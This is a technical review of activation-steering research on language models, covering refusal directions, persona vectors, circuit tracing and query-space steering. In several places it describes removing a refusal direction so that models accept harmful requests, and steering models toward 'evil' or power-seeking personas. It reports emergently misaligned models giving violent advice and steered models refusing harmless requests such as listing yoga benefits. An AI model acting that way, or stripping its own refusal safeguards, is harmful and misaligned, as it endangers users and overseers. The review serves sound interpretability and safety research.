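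They added this vector, at its original length, to every token at the layer it came from. The shift equals the gap between the average harmless and the average harmful activation, so it is not extreme. They gave the models 100 harmless instructions from a standard dataset. The models rarely refused any of these without steering, but refused even ordinary requests when the vector was added. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

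The refusal measure counts stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it doesn't show why a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open what the direction means. The direction could stand for refusal, for harm or danger, or for something with no simple name. The yoga answer fits more than one of these readings, because the model may have come to treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have started to refuse and then written a plausible reason.

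### Character traits and emergent misalignment

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Beckmann and Butlin review work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found such vectors by prompting a model to show or suppress a trait and contrasting the resulting activations. They found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour in further tests.

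The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that extracting a persona vector requires only a written description of the trait. The vector comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, describes a sycophantic model as one that emphasizes praise and agreement and tells users what they want to hear.

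Adding a persona vector brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. But subtraction doesn't cleanly test whether the model needs that direction to show the trait, because it also shifts activations that show no sign of the trait and may work by pushing the model towards the opposite trait.

Persona vectors also help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 samples of insecure code. The model then expressed anti-human views and gave violent advice, while control models fine-tuned on secure code did neither. Another model, fine-tuned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, chose Hitler as a dinner guest.

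Insecure code contains no information about dinner guests, so the training data cannot have taught the model these answers directly. Beckmann and Butlin cite four groups, including Soligo and colleagues (2025), for the explanation that fine-tuning shifts the model along a direction it already has. Another of these groups, Wang and colleagues (2025), compared a misaligned model with the original and found that the feature that had changed most was a "toxic persona" direction. Adding this direction caused misalignment, and subtracting it reduced misalignment. Chen and colleagues found that their vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

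These results make a shared direction a plausible cause of the broad change, but they do not show that fine-tuning alters nothing else. The trait vectors also aren't independent. Several of them shifted together during fine-tuning, so a model that becomes more "evil" may also become more sycophantic.

### Clarifying questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Jalal-Kamali (2026) steered the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. He gave it 100 requests that conflicted mildly with the values developers usually train into models, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering.

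A linear probe on the last token before the reply predicted which of the two behaviours the model would show with 87% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had not written any of the replies, reached 72%. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be ambiguity in the request.

Jalal-Kamali built the steering vector from half of the requests by taking the mean difference between the two kinds of request at layer 40 of 80 and scaling it to length 1. He then added it at every token while the model answered the other half.

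| Steering strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that asked a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Activations at this layer typically have length 12, so at both ends of the table the steering vector was as long as a typical activation. The model still wrote fluent, relevant text. General disruption is unlikely to explain the effect, because steering vectors of equal length in opposite directions had opposite results.

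Removing the direction from every layer cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50. When he swapped the two halves, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of most replies. The vectors from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they pointed in largely the same direction. Some clarifying questions remained, so the model must have other ways of producing them.

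### The bottleneck explanation

A single vector can change many different outputs at once. A refusal involves an apology, a reason and the absence of an answer, and an "evil" persona affects replies about code, politics and dinner guests. The bottleneck explanation is that many different inputs affect one internal variable, which many later components use, so changing it changes all the outputs that depend on it.

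For example, suppose a model computes a refusal score

z = harm + privacy,

where the two terms measure how harmful a request is and how much private information it seeks. Later layers set the log-odds of opening with an apology to 3z − 3, and the log-odds of giving a warning to 2z − 2. For a harmless request, z = 0 and both are negative. Adding a vector that raises z by 2 turns them into 3 and 2, so the model probably apologizes and warns. A request with a harm score of 2 would have had the same effect, since the later layers only receive z.

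This explanation requires z to have a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis does, but it also requires harm and privacy to influence the reply almost entirely through z. Removing z should therefore prevent the behaviour whatever caused it, and holding z fixed should block the effect of changes upstream of it.

Beckmann and Butlin propose that persona vectors are "gateway features" that determine which of the model's many existing lines of inference become active. As evidence, they note that persona steering works in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if a persona must be set before later components act on it.

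But a vector added late has fewer layers to act through under any explanation, and the later layers may no longer use the steered tokens. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) found this in LLaVA-Next, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The researchers steered the image tokens with the mean difference between two kinds of object. Steering an image of hay bales towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. The vectors worked best in early layers. After layer 12, setting all the image tokens to zero did not make the descriptions noticeably less coherent, because the text tokens already held the information.

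Rajaram and colleagues also built vectors for the same objects from text instead of images, but these steered the image tokens no better than random vectors. So a vector must match what later components read at the steered tokens, and a direction that represents the same concept elsewhere in the model may have no effect there.

Representations that change with the persona are better evidence for gateway features. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues (2026), that tracks a model's preference for a task. For the ordinary assistant, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. Under an evil persona, it becomes high for phishing. The persona therefore affects the model's internal assessment of tasks as well as the style of its replies.

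In the sentiment experiments, punctuation tokens were a partial bottleneck. In Pythia, the sentiment of a phrase is gathered at the comma or full stop that follows it, and attention heads copy it from there to later tokens. Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights and swapped the information that the heads copied. Swapping only what came from the commas reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 37%, swapping only what came from the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping both reduced it by 75%. About half of the information therefore did not pass through the commas in this test. When 22 irrelevant tokens separated the phrase from the question, the full stop mattered more than the phrase itself.

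*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the broadest evidence for widely shared directions. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute a Jacobian, which describes how a small change in the activation at one token affects the final activations at that token and all later ones. They average it over many positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token in the vocabulary, and is the direction that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later.

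Gurnee and colleagues report that these directions connect to the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other directions. When they suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on complex reasoning. They compare this part to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a shared store of information that many processes can use.

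Their results support the claim that many components read the same directions. But there is a direction for every token in the vocabulary, so the results don't show that all the information relevant to a behaviour passes through just one. The method also selects directions for their average effect on later output, which partly explains why their effects are broad. A refusal or persona vector isn't necessarily one of these shared directions. In the experiment closest to steering, they trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved without interruptions, and removing the representations added by this training, such as those for "honest" and "integrity", undid most of the improvement. That behaviour depended on several shared directions rather than one.

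### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

If refusal is a bottleneck, the model's representation of a request's harmfulness should be one of several inputs to it and have its own direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They concentrated on harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, since these cases separate harmfulness from refusal.

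Activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests at the last token of the user's instruction, but closer to those for accepted harmless requests at the last token before the reply. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that the model first represents whether the request is harmful and then, a few tokens later, whether it will refuse.

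The difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference between refused and accepted requests at the second position gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, whereas activations for refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

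In Llama 3, the harmfulness vector made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal vector up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness vector was much weaker than the refusal vector. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differed between kinds of risk, while refusal directions were more alike. We would expect this from a bottleneck, where many kinds of harm lead to a similar refusal signal. The weak effect in two of the models is harder to explain this way, unless harmfulness is only one of several inputs to the refusal signal and often not enough by itself.

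They then designed a task in which the two vectors should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the correct answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness vector changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector left them at "No". In terms of the refusal score z, the harmfulness vector raises the harm term, which the question is about, while the refusal vector raises z directly.

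The opposite effects are strong evidence that the two directions play different roles, but weaker evidence that the refusal vector leaves the model's judgement unchanged. A vector that promotes refusals will also promote the word "No", which could hide a change in judgement. The reverse test on harmful requests has the same problem. Subtracting the refusal vector left the answer at "Certainly", but this subtraction also promotes agreement. A better test would use two answer words unrelated to accepting or refusing.

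*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds, those of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and those of requests that lack necessary details. Each kind had a distinct direction, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all kinds share, with further features that affect the style of the refusal. Removal experiments, however, showed that several components contribute to refusal, so no single direction accounts for all of it.

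Similarly, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, even though they pointed in quite different directions. It would explain this if the vectors all fed into the same bottleneck, but the paper warns that low cosine similarity between vectors doesn't show whether their mechanisms differ.

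Researchers could test the bottleneck explanation more directly by adding the harmfulness vector while holding the component along the refusal direction at its unsteered value. If the extra refusals disappeared, harmfulness would be acting through the refusal direction. If they remained, it would be affecting the reply in some other way.

### Interventions that create their own pathway

Intervening along a direction can change the output even though the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when a vector combines two unrelated directions. Activations along the first differ between the two kinds of prompt being compared, but have no effect on later components. The second direction can change the output but is normally dormant, meaning that activations along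 it are the same for both kinds of prompt.

Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Suppose prompt A gives the activation (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), and later layers read only the second coordinate. The first coordinate identifies the prompt but has no effect, while the second is dormant. Now patch B with the component from A along u = (1, 1)/√2. The components are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the patched activation is

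(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produced, and the output changes. This makes u appear to carry the difference between A and B, although the model never used it for that purpose. Removing u has the same flaw, because it turns A's activation into (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the coordinate that later layers read.

Such combinations are easy to find inside MLP layers. Because the neurons usually outnumber the residual stream's dimensions four to one, at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. In a task where a model completes a sentence with the right name, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, even though earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

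Such a direction may not always be an illusion. Suppose instead that A gives (1, −1), B gives (−1, 1), and later layers read the sum of the coordinates, which is 0 for both. Patching only the first coordinate from A into B changes the sum to 2. Later layers do read the information in this coordinate, but the second coordinate normally cancels it. The same patch also fits the description of an illusion, because (1, 0) is half of (1, −1), which has no effect, plus half of (1, 1), which is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They think real cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to occur in almost every MLP layer between two components that exchange information.

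They still accept some interventions on single directions. In the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

DAS searches for any direction that changes the output, so it can find a dormant one. Comparing the result with a random direction doesn't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to have a large dormant component that changes the output in the intended way. The mean difference v is safer because it has no component along a dormant direction w (w·v = 0) if w has the same average value with and without the behaviour.

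The sentiment result that relied on DAS therefore needs a separate check, which Tigges and colleagues provide for the commas. Removing the DAS direction at every comma lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. They also replaced each comma's entire activation with an average comma activation, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of direction, and accuracy fell by 19 points.

The vectors for refusal and clarifying questions are mean differences, but they have a related weakness. The researchers computed them at tokens just before the reply, then added them at every token. At earlier tokens, the component along the vector may normally stay constant, so adding the vector there could activate a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. Removing the component is less vulnerable, because removing one that is already close to zero changes little.

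## What steering changes in the attention heads

When a researcher adds the same steering vector at every position, much of its effect on which positions an attention head attends to cancels out, but its effect on what the head copies from them remains.

### Adding the same vector at every position

Let x(t) be the normalized vector of token *t*. When a head updates token *t*, it gives each token *s* the score x(t)·Mx(s), where the matrix M combines the head's query and key matrices and includes the division by the square root of the head's dimension. Ignore normalization for now, so that steering simply adds αv to every x. The score becomes

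x(t)·Mx(s) + α x(t)·Mv + α v·Mx(s) + α² v·Mv.

For a given token *t*, the head compares the scores of all the tokens *s* it could read from. The terms α x(t)·Mv and α² v·Mv are the same for all of them. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so these terms cancel, and only α v·Mx(s) can redirect attention. For any two source tokens *i* and *j*, the ratio of their attention weights changes by the factor

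exp(α v·M(x(i) − x(j))).

The steering vector changes both the queries and the keys, but only the change to the queries affects a head's attention weights. *DISCO* (2025), which steers queries, keys and values separately, proves that adding one vector to all of a head's keys leaves its attention weights unchanged, while adding one to the queries shifts attention towards tokens whose keys align with it.

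Now let A'(t, s) be the attention weights after steering. The head adds to token *t*

Σ A'(t, s) W_O W_V (x(s) + αv) = Σ A'(t, s) W_O W_V x(s) + α W_O W_V v.

Because the attention weights sum to one, the head contributes α W_O W_V v whichever tokens it reads from.

For example, suppose token 3 reads from itself and the two tokens before it, and that x(1) = (1, 0), x(2) = (0, 1) and x(3) = (1, 1). Let M and W_O W_V both be the identity matrix, so that scores are ordinary dot products and the head copies its input unchanged. Steering with v = (1, 0) and α = 1 gives:

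| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without steering | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention weight without steering | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Score with steering | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Attention weight with steering | 24% | 9% | 67% |

Each steered score includes 1 from x(3)·v and 1 from v·v. Subtracting both leaves 2, 1 and 3, which give the same attention weights. These reduced scores are 1 higher than the unsteered scores for tokens 1 and 3, which match *v*, and unchanged for token 2.

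This head's output is the weighted average of its inputs, and steering moves it from (0.79, 0.79) to (1.91, 0.76). If the attention weights were frozen at their unsteered values, the output would be (1.79, 0.79). So of the 1.12 increase in the first coordinate, 1 comes from the value path and 0.12 from the redirected attention. With a different M, the redirected attention could matter much more.

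### Why the cancellation is only approximate

The derivation left out normalization. With RMSNorm, token *s* enters the head as c(s)(h(s) + αv), where c(s) is one divided by the root mean square of the steered vector, and M and W_V absorb the learned scaling factors. The score is then multiplied by c(t)c(s). Since c(s) differs between tokens, the terms that cancelled without normalization now cancel exactly only if all the steered vectors have the same length.

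A long steering vector can also make attention more even, without matching any particular key, because normalization shrinks the original scores. If *v* is as long as a typical activation and orthogonal to it, adding *v* makes the activation √2 times as long. Normalization then shrinks each token's original content by a factor of √2, so the term x(t)·Mx(s) halves. A score difference of 2, which gives one token 7.4 times as much attention as another, becomes a difference of 1, which gives it 2.7 times as much.

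Normalization affects the value path less. The head still adds a multiple of W_O W_V v, so the direction is the same for every prompt, but the size now varies somewhat with c(s) for the tokens the head attends to.

Most current models, including recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. This replaces M with a matrix that depends on the distance between *t* and *s*, so x(t)·Mv and v·Mv vary with distance and no longer cancel. These two terms can make a head favour nearer or more distant tokens, regardless of what those tokens contain. Rotary encoding does not rotate the values, so the value term is unaffected.

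Steering only some positions has a larger effect on attention. If the vector enters only at token 3 in the example, the scores are 2, 1 and 5, and token 3 directs 94% of its attention to itself instead of 67%. The keys of tokens 1 and 2 haven't changed, so the contributions from the steered key no longer cancel. Contrastive activation addition steers only the tokens after the user's prompt, so it can shift attention between the prompt and the reply. The value term also shrinks in proportion to the attention to unsteered tokens.

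The derivation covers only αv itself. After the first steered layer, the stream also contains the responses of heads and MLP layers to αv, which differ from token to token. The attention patterns of later heads can therefore change even if αv alone would not have changed them. Measuring the size of this effect requires experiments on the whole network.

### Tracing refusal through the network

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced refusal steering in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They built a difference-in-means vector and added it to every token, as Arditi and colleagues had done, at one layer per model (15 in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 20 in Qwen). Adding the vector raised the refusal rate on 100 harmless requests from almost zero to 97–100%. Subtracting it reduced refusals of harmful requests.

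They treated the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the steered layer's residual stream and the final output. An edge runs from the output of one node to the input of a later one, with separate edges for a head's queries, keys and values. An edge is important if replacing its unsteered signal with the steered one moves the model's prediction towards the steered next token. They measured this movement by the difference between the logits of the tokens that the steered and unsteered models would choose.

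Gemma has 8,790 such edges after the steered layer, and Qwen has 195,865. Patching them one at a time would take too long, so Cheng and colleagues estimated each edge's importance as

(change in the signal) · (average gradient at the receiving node).

The change in the signal is the difference between the sending node's steered and unsteered outputs. The gradient measures how the logit difference responds to a small change at the receiving node. Since steering isn't a small change, the gradient was averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and full.

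Most earlier patching studies examined the prediction of a single token. Cheng and colleagues extended the method to whole replies. They fed a finished steered reply back to the model and repeated the calculation at each position where the steered and unsteered models predicted different next tokens. They did the same with unsteered replies, for both harmless and harmful requests, and averaged the results.

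A circuit is a set of edges that connects the steered layer to the output. The test for a circuit is to steer the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. About 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the change in the logit difference. The remaining edges recovered almost none of it on their own. Random circuits with twice as many edges recovered less than 10%.

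The logit difference measures whether the model favours the steered token when the previous tokens already come from the chosen reply, which isn't the same as the refusal rate. But the result shows that the effect of steering is concentrated in a small part of the network, and that the ranking of edges identifies that part.

### Different vectors, overlapping circuits

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two steering vectors at the same layer, one to make replies with the desired behaviour more probable, and the other to make such replies more probable than replies without it. These two vectors and the difference-in-means vector pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 between them.

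The vectors' circuits were much more alike. About 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another. The largest circuits contained only about 14% of all edges, so a random selection would have overlapped far less. The circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another.

The three vectors were not entirely independent, however. Cheng and colleagues trained the two learned vectors on compliant replies to harmful requests, which they generated by steering the model with the difference-in-means vector. This may have made the learned vectors more likely to use the same circuit. All three vectors were also added at the same layer, so they had the same later components to act through.

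The most important edges in each circuit mostly lead to MLP layers, attention values and the output. The table below covers the top 100 edges in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen for the difference-in-means vector.

| Destination of the edge | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| Attention keys | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Attention values | 16% | 32% | 24% |
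| MLP layers | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Final output | 34% | 8% | 14% |

Query edges make up 35% of the whole circuit in Llama and 37% in Qwen, less than their 58% and 65% shares of all possible edges. The vector does reach the queries, but most of these edges are among the less important ones in the circuit.

### Freezing attention weights and values

Cheng and colleagues then froze the attention weights and the values, one at a time. Before generating each token, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far, stored its attention weights, and used them in every layer of the steered run. They froze the values in the same way.

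They also removed two smaller parts of the effect. In one intervention, they subtracted the normalized steering vector from the input to each head's value matrix, which removes the constant term α W_O W_V v but leaves the changes that earlier heads and MLP layers make in response to steering. In the other, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to each MLP layer.

The table shows how often the steered models still refused harmless requests, with refusals again identified by stock phrases. The last column gives the average loss of steering performance across the three models and across harmless and harmful requests.

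| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full steering | 100% | 97% | 98% | |
| Attention weights frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83% |
| Values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64% |
| Direct value term removed | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47% |
| Direct MLP input removed | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45% |

All three models still refused most harmless requests when the attention weights were frozen. Freezing the values eliminated nearly all refusals in Llama and about half in the other two models. Refusal steering therefore works mainly by changing what heads copy, although the attention weights also contribute somewhat, particularly in Llama.

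Removing the direct value term caused nearly three quarters as much loss as freezing the values. Much of the effect therefore comes from the vector passing directly through the value matrices, without earlier components transforming it first. The models differ, though. Qwen still refused 81% of requests after the direct value term was removed, but only 38% after the direct MLP input was removed.

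These losses overlap, since the average losses from freezing the attention weights, freezing the values and removing the direct MLP input add up to 118%. If an MLP layer responds to the steering vector and a later head copies that response, removing the MLP input and freezing the values interrupt the same pathway.

Steering can also affect frozen attention weights through the generated text, because the unsteered run that supplies the weights processes what the steered model has already generated. Once the reply begins with "I cannot", an unsteered model would probably continue refusing and attend to the tokens that help it do so, so the stored weights may reflect the refusal. This matters less for the first token of the reply, which has no steered text before it, and refusals usually begin with a stock phrase. For behaviours that develop over several paragraphs, the generated text could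 account for much more of the effect.

### Steering value vectors

Steering makes each head add a multiple of W_O W_V v, which Cheng and colleagues call the head's steering value vector. Its direction depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights, including the learned factors in the normalization, so one can examine it before running the model on any prompt. Sinii and colleagues had earlier derived a version without normalization, in a study of the value path in steering vectors for reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' extension of that derivation omits rotary encoding, which does not affect the value term.

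Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to these vectors. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, all three steering vectors promoted words related to "forbidden". With the vector trained on desired replies, other heads promoted words such as "NEVER", "integrity" and "honesty".

That steering vector itself promoted fragments such as "httphttps" and the Italian word for "disambiguation". The difference-in-means vector in Llama was similarly uninformative, but its steering value vectors promoted words connected with harm and refusal. In these cases, the value matrices convert the steering vector into directions that promote relevant words.

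One head in layer 17 of Gemma worked against steering. Its steering value vector promoted no recognizable concept, but the negated vector promoted words related to harm, so the head was subtracting the concept that other heads were adding. Cheng and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, because a vector that aligns with a useful input direction in one head may also overlap with an unwanted direction in another.

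The logit lens results are less conclusive than the freezing experiments. Cheng and colleagues picked the most interpretable words from the top 20 for each head, though they also list all 20. Recognizable words don't show that the head's contribution changes the reply. Heads in later layers also varied between methods, and one promoted harm-related words with two of the steering vectors, but these words did not appear among the top 100 for the third.

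### Removing most of the vector's entries

The same gradients can show which entries of a steering vector matter. For each entry, Cheng and colleagues estimated how much a unit increase would favour the steered reply and set entries with low estimates to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect after losing about 85% of their entries in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen.

Llama answered 3% of harmless requests when steered with the full difference-in-means vector. It answered 3.5% when 96.2% of the vector's entries were removed, using the gradient to choose which to keep. Removing the same number at random raised the figure to 96.5%, and removing the smallest entries raised it to 66%. The small set of entries chosen with the gradient therefore produced nearly the same behaviour as the full vector. But when 99.3% of the entries were removed, the model answered 88.5% of the harmless requests.

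Removing up to about 40% of the vector's entries at random preserved most of the effect, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that many entries carry the same signal. Geometry alone could explain much of this. After 40% of the entries are removed at random, the remaining vector's component along the original is on average 60% as long, so the result resembles weaker steering with some added noise. If steering at 60% of the usual strength still causes refusals, the effect would survive without any special redundancy among the entries.

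At each threshold, the three steering vectors kept more of the same entries than chance would predict. This overlap is consistent with the shared circuits, but it does not make the shared entries a separate refusal mechanism, because they are still parts of one direction. Removing entries also does not necessarily reduce how much a vector disturbs the model. In Gemma, the full vector raised perplexity on general text from 12.8 to 17.6, meaning the model predicted the text less well. The vector with 84% of its entries removed raised it to 20.1.

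Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, used one layer per model and did not examine the MLP layers closely, even though these receive about half of the most important edges. The small role of the attention weights may therefore be specific to refusal or to the layers they chose.

### Steering through the queries

Query-space steering adds a vector directly to each head's queries and leaves its keys and values unchanged, so within that head it can act only through the attention weights. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik studied this method in Llama 3.1 8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

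Adding a vector *r* with strength λ to the queries changes the score for token *s* by λ r·k(s)/√d_head, where k(s) is the token's key. The attention weights stay the same if this change is equal for all tokens, which requires *r* to be orthogonal to every difference between their keys. The same condition applies to the term v·Mx(s) in residual-stream steering, except that here the vector is added after the query matrix.

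Luo and colleagues found that in texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens and the others the tail. Query steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, and stronger steering moved more of it. One model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the prompt stated it.

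They then tried to prevent any change in attention by removing from *r* the main directions along which the keys differed. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect and restored performance on other tasks. This method therefore both steers the model and harms its performance on other tasks by redirecting attention.

Their solution, called SKOP for "Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections", only protects the balance of attention between focus and tail tokens. It works in three steps:

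1. For each head, collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens on ordinary tasks.
2. Find the few directions that account for 90% of these differences, measured by their squared size, and remove the components of *r* along them.
3. Apply this correction only to the 20% of heads where steering would otherwise disturb the balance most.

In the three-token example, suppose the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the query vector is *r* = (1, 0), and a task requires the balance between tokens 1 and 2 to stay the same. The keys of tokens 1 and 2 differ by (1, −1). The projection removes the component of *r* along this difference, leaving (0.5, 0.5), which raises the scores of tokens 1 and 2 by 0.5 each and that of token 3 by 1. The steering vector can still redirect attention to token 3, but it no longer favours token 1 over token 2.

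The results for Llama 3.1 8B include contrastive activation addition for comparison. Another language model rated the behaviours from 1 to 4. The mathematics score is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Method | Power-seeking | Corrigibility | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 1.94 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 3.22 | 22.5 |
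| Query steering with SKOP | 2.51 | 3.19 | 66.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 2.49 | 2.79 | 14.0 |

SKOP preserved nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's mathematical ability. In a test of finding specific facts in 16,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. This test used only one model and one behaviour, putting the reply in quotation marks.

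Luo and colleagues suspect that SKOP still steers because it can shift attention among the focus tokens, but they did not isolate this effect. They did not test whether redirected attention explains the damage from residual-stream steering, which also changes keys, values and MLP inputs. They applied the vectors at every layer and tuned the strength for the greatest steering effect, so the losses are probably larger than they would be with a weaker intervention at one layer.

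### Steering a model to read a different fact

A looped transformer applies the same group of layers several times. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped models to follow arrows from node to node in a graph. They then froze the models and learned two maps, each of which changed the activations before one additional loop. The first was meant to move the answer forward one node, and the second to move it forward two. On new graphs, one model's answer moved forward one node 99.6% of the time with the first map and 48.2% of the time without steering. With the second map, it moved forward two nodes 98.2% of the time.

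An initial experiment confirmed that the attention weights determined which fact a head used. For example, in one graph the model is at C and an arrow leads from C to D. In a second graph the model is at A, one arrow leads from A to B and another from C to E, so the correct answer is B. Copying one head's attention weights from the first run into the second made the model answer E in 78% of cases, because the head now read the entry for C. Copying the head's whole output made the model answer D in 81% of cases, because the output already contained the fact from the first graph.

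Wu, Hu and Zhang then transferred attention weights between steered and unsteered runs on the same graph. Across three models, copying the steered weights into the unsteered run raised the frequency of one-step answers from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying the unsteered weights into the steered run reduced it from 99.7% to 68.1%. Attention weights therefore accounted for a substantial part, but not all, of the steering effect.

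They also swapped weights between runs with the one-step and two-step maps. Putting weights from the two-step run into the one-step run increased two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap increased one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

The effect was even stronger in a lightly fine-tuned version of Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. The model read sentences about people passing on a letter and had to say who held it after eight transfers. The unsteered model answered none of 256 questions correctly, and the fully steered model answered 251 correctly. Copying only the steered attention weights of 16 heads in the last loop into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none.

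These results come from a different task and a different kind of steering than the refusal results. Wu, Hu and Zhang used a learned map that multiplies each token's activation by a matrix and adds a constant, so each token receives a different change. If δ(s) is the change to token *s*, the score includes x(t)·Mδ(s), which varies between source tokens and does not cancel. Such a map can redirect attention in more ways than a fixed vector can. The three graph models are also not a random sample, because Wu, Hu and Zhang selected models that already showed both one-step and two-step movement.

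### Models that report their own steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven language models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept. On concepts outside the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and had no false positives.

To see how the information reached the answer, they held the attention outputs of Gemma 2 9B at their unsteered values over a growing range of layers after the vector was added. The table shows the probability that the model reports being steered, for three concepts.

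| Layers with frozen attention outputs | Anger | Fear | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.723 | 0.498 | 0.520 |
| 29–30 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.387 |
| 29–37 | 0.482 | 0.434 | 0.332 |
| 29–41 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.332 |
| No steering vector | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

Freezing the attention outputs in all the layers removed most or all of the difference between steered and unsteered prompts, so attention is necessary for much of the detection in these three cases. But freezing an attention output removes the effects of changes to both the attention weights and the values, so the experiment does not show that the model detects steering by reading from different tokens. These results are compatible with those for refusal.

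No small group of heads seems to be responsible for detection. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa disabled the five most important heads in any one layer, detection changed by less than three percentage points. When they let attention in layers 29 and 30 respond normally but stopped the injected change from continuing to later layers, detection returned to its unsteered level, so the heads in those two layers weren't sufficient by themselves.

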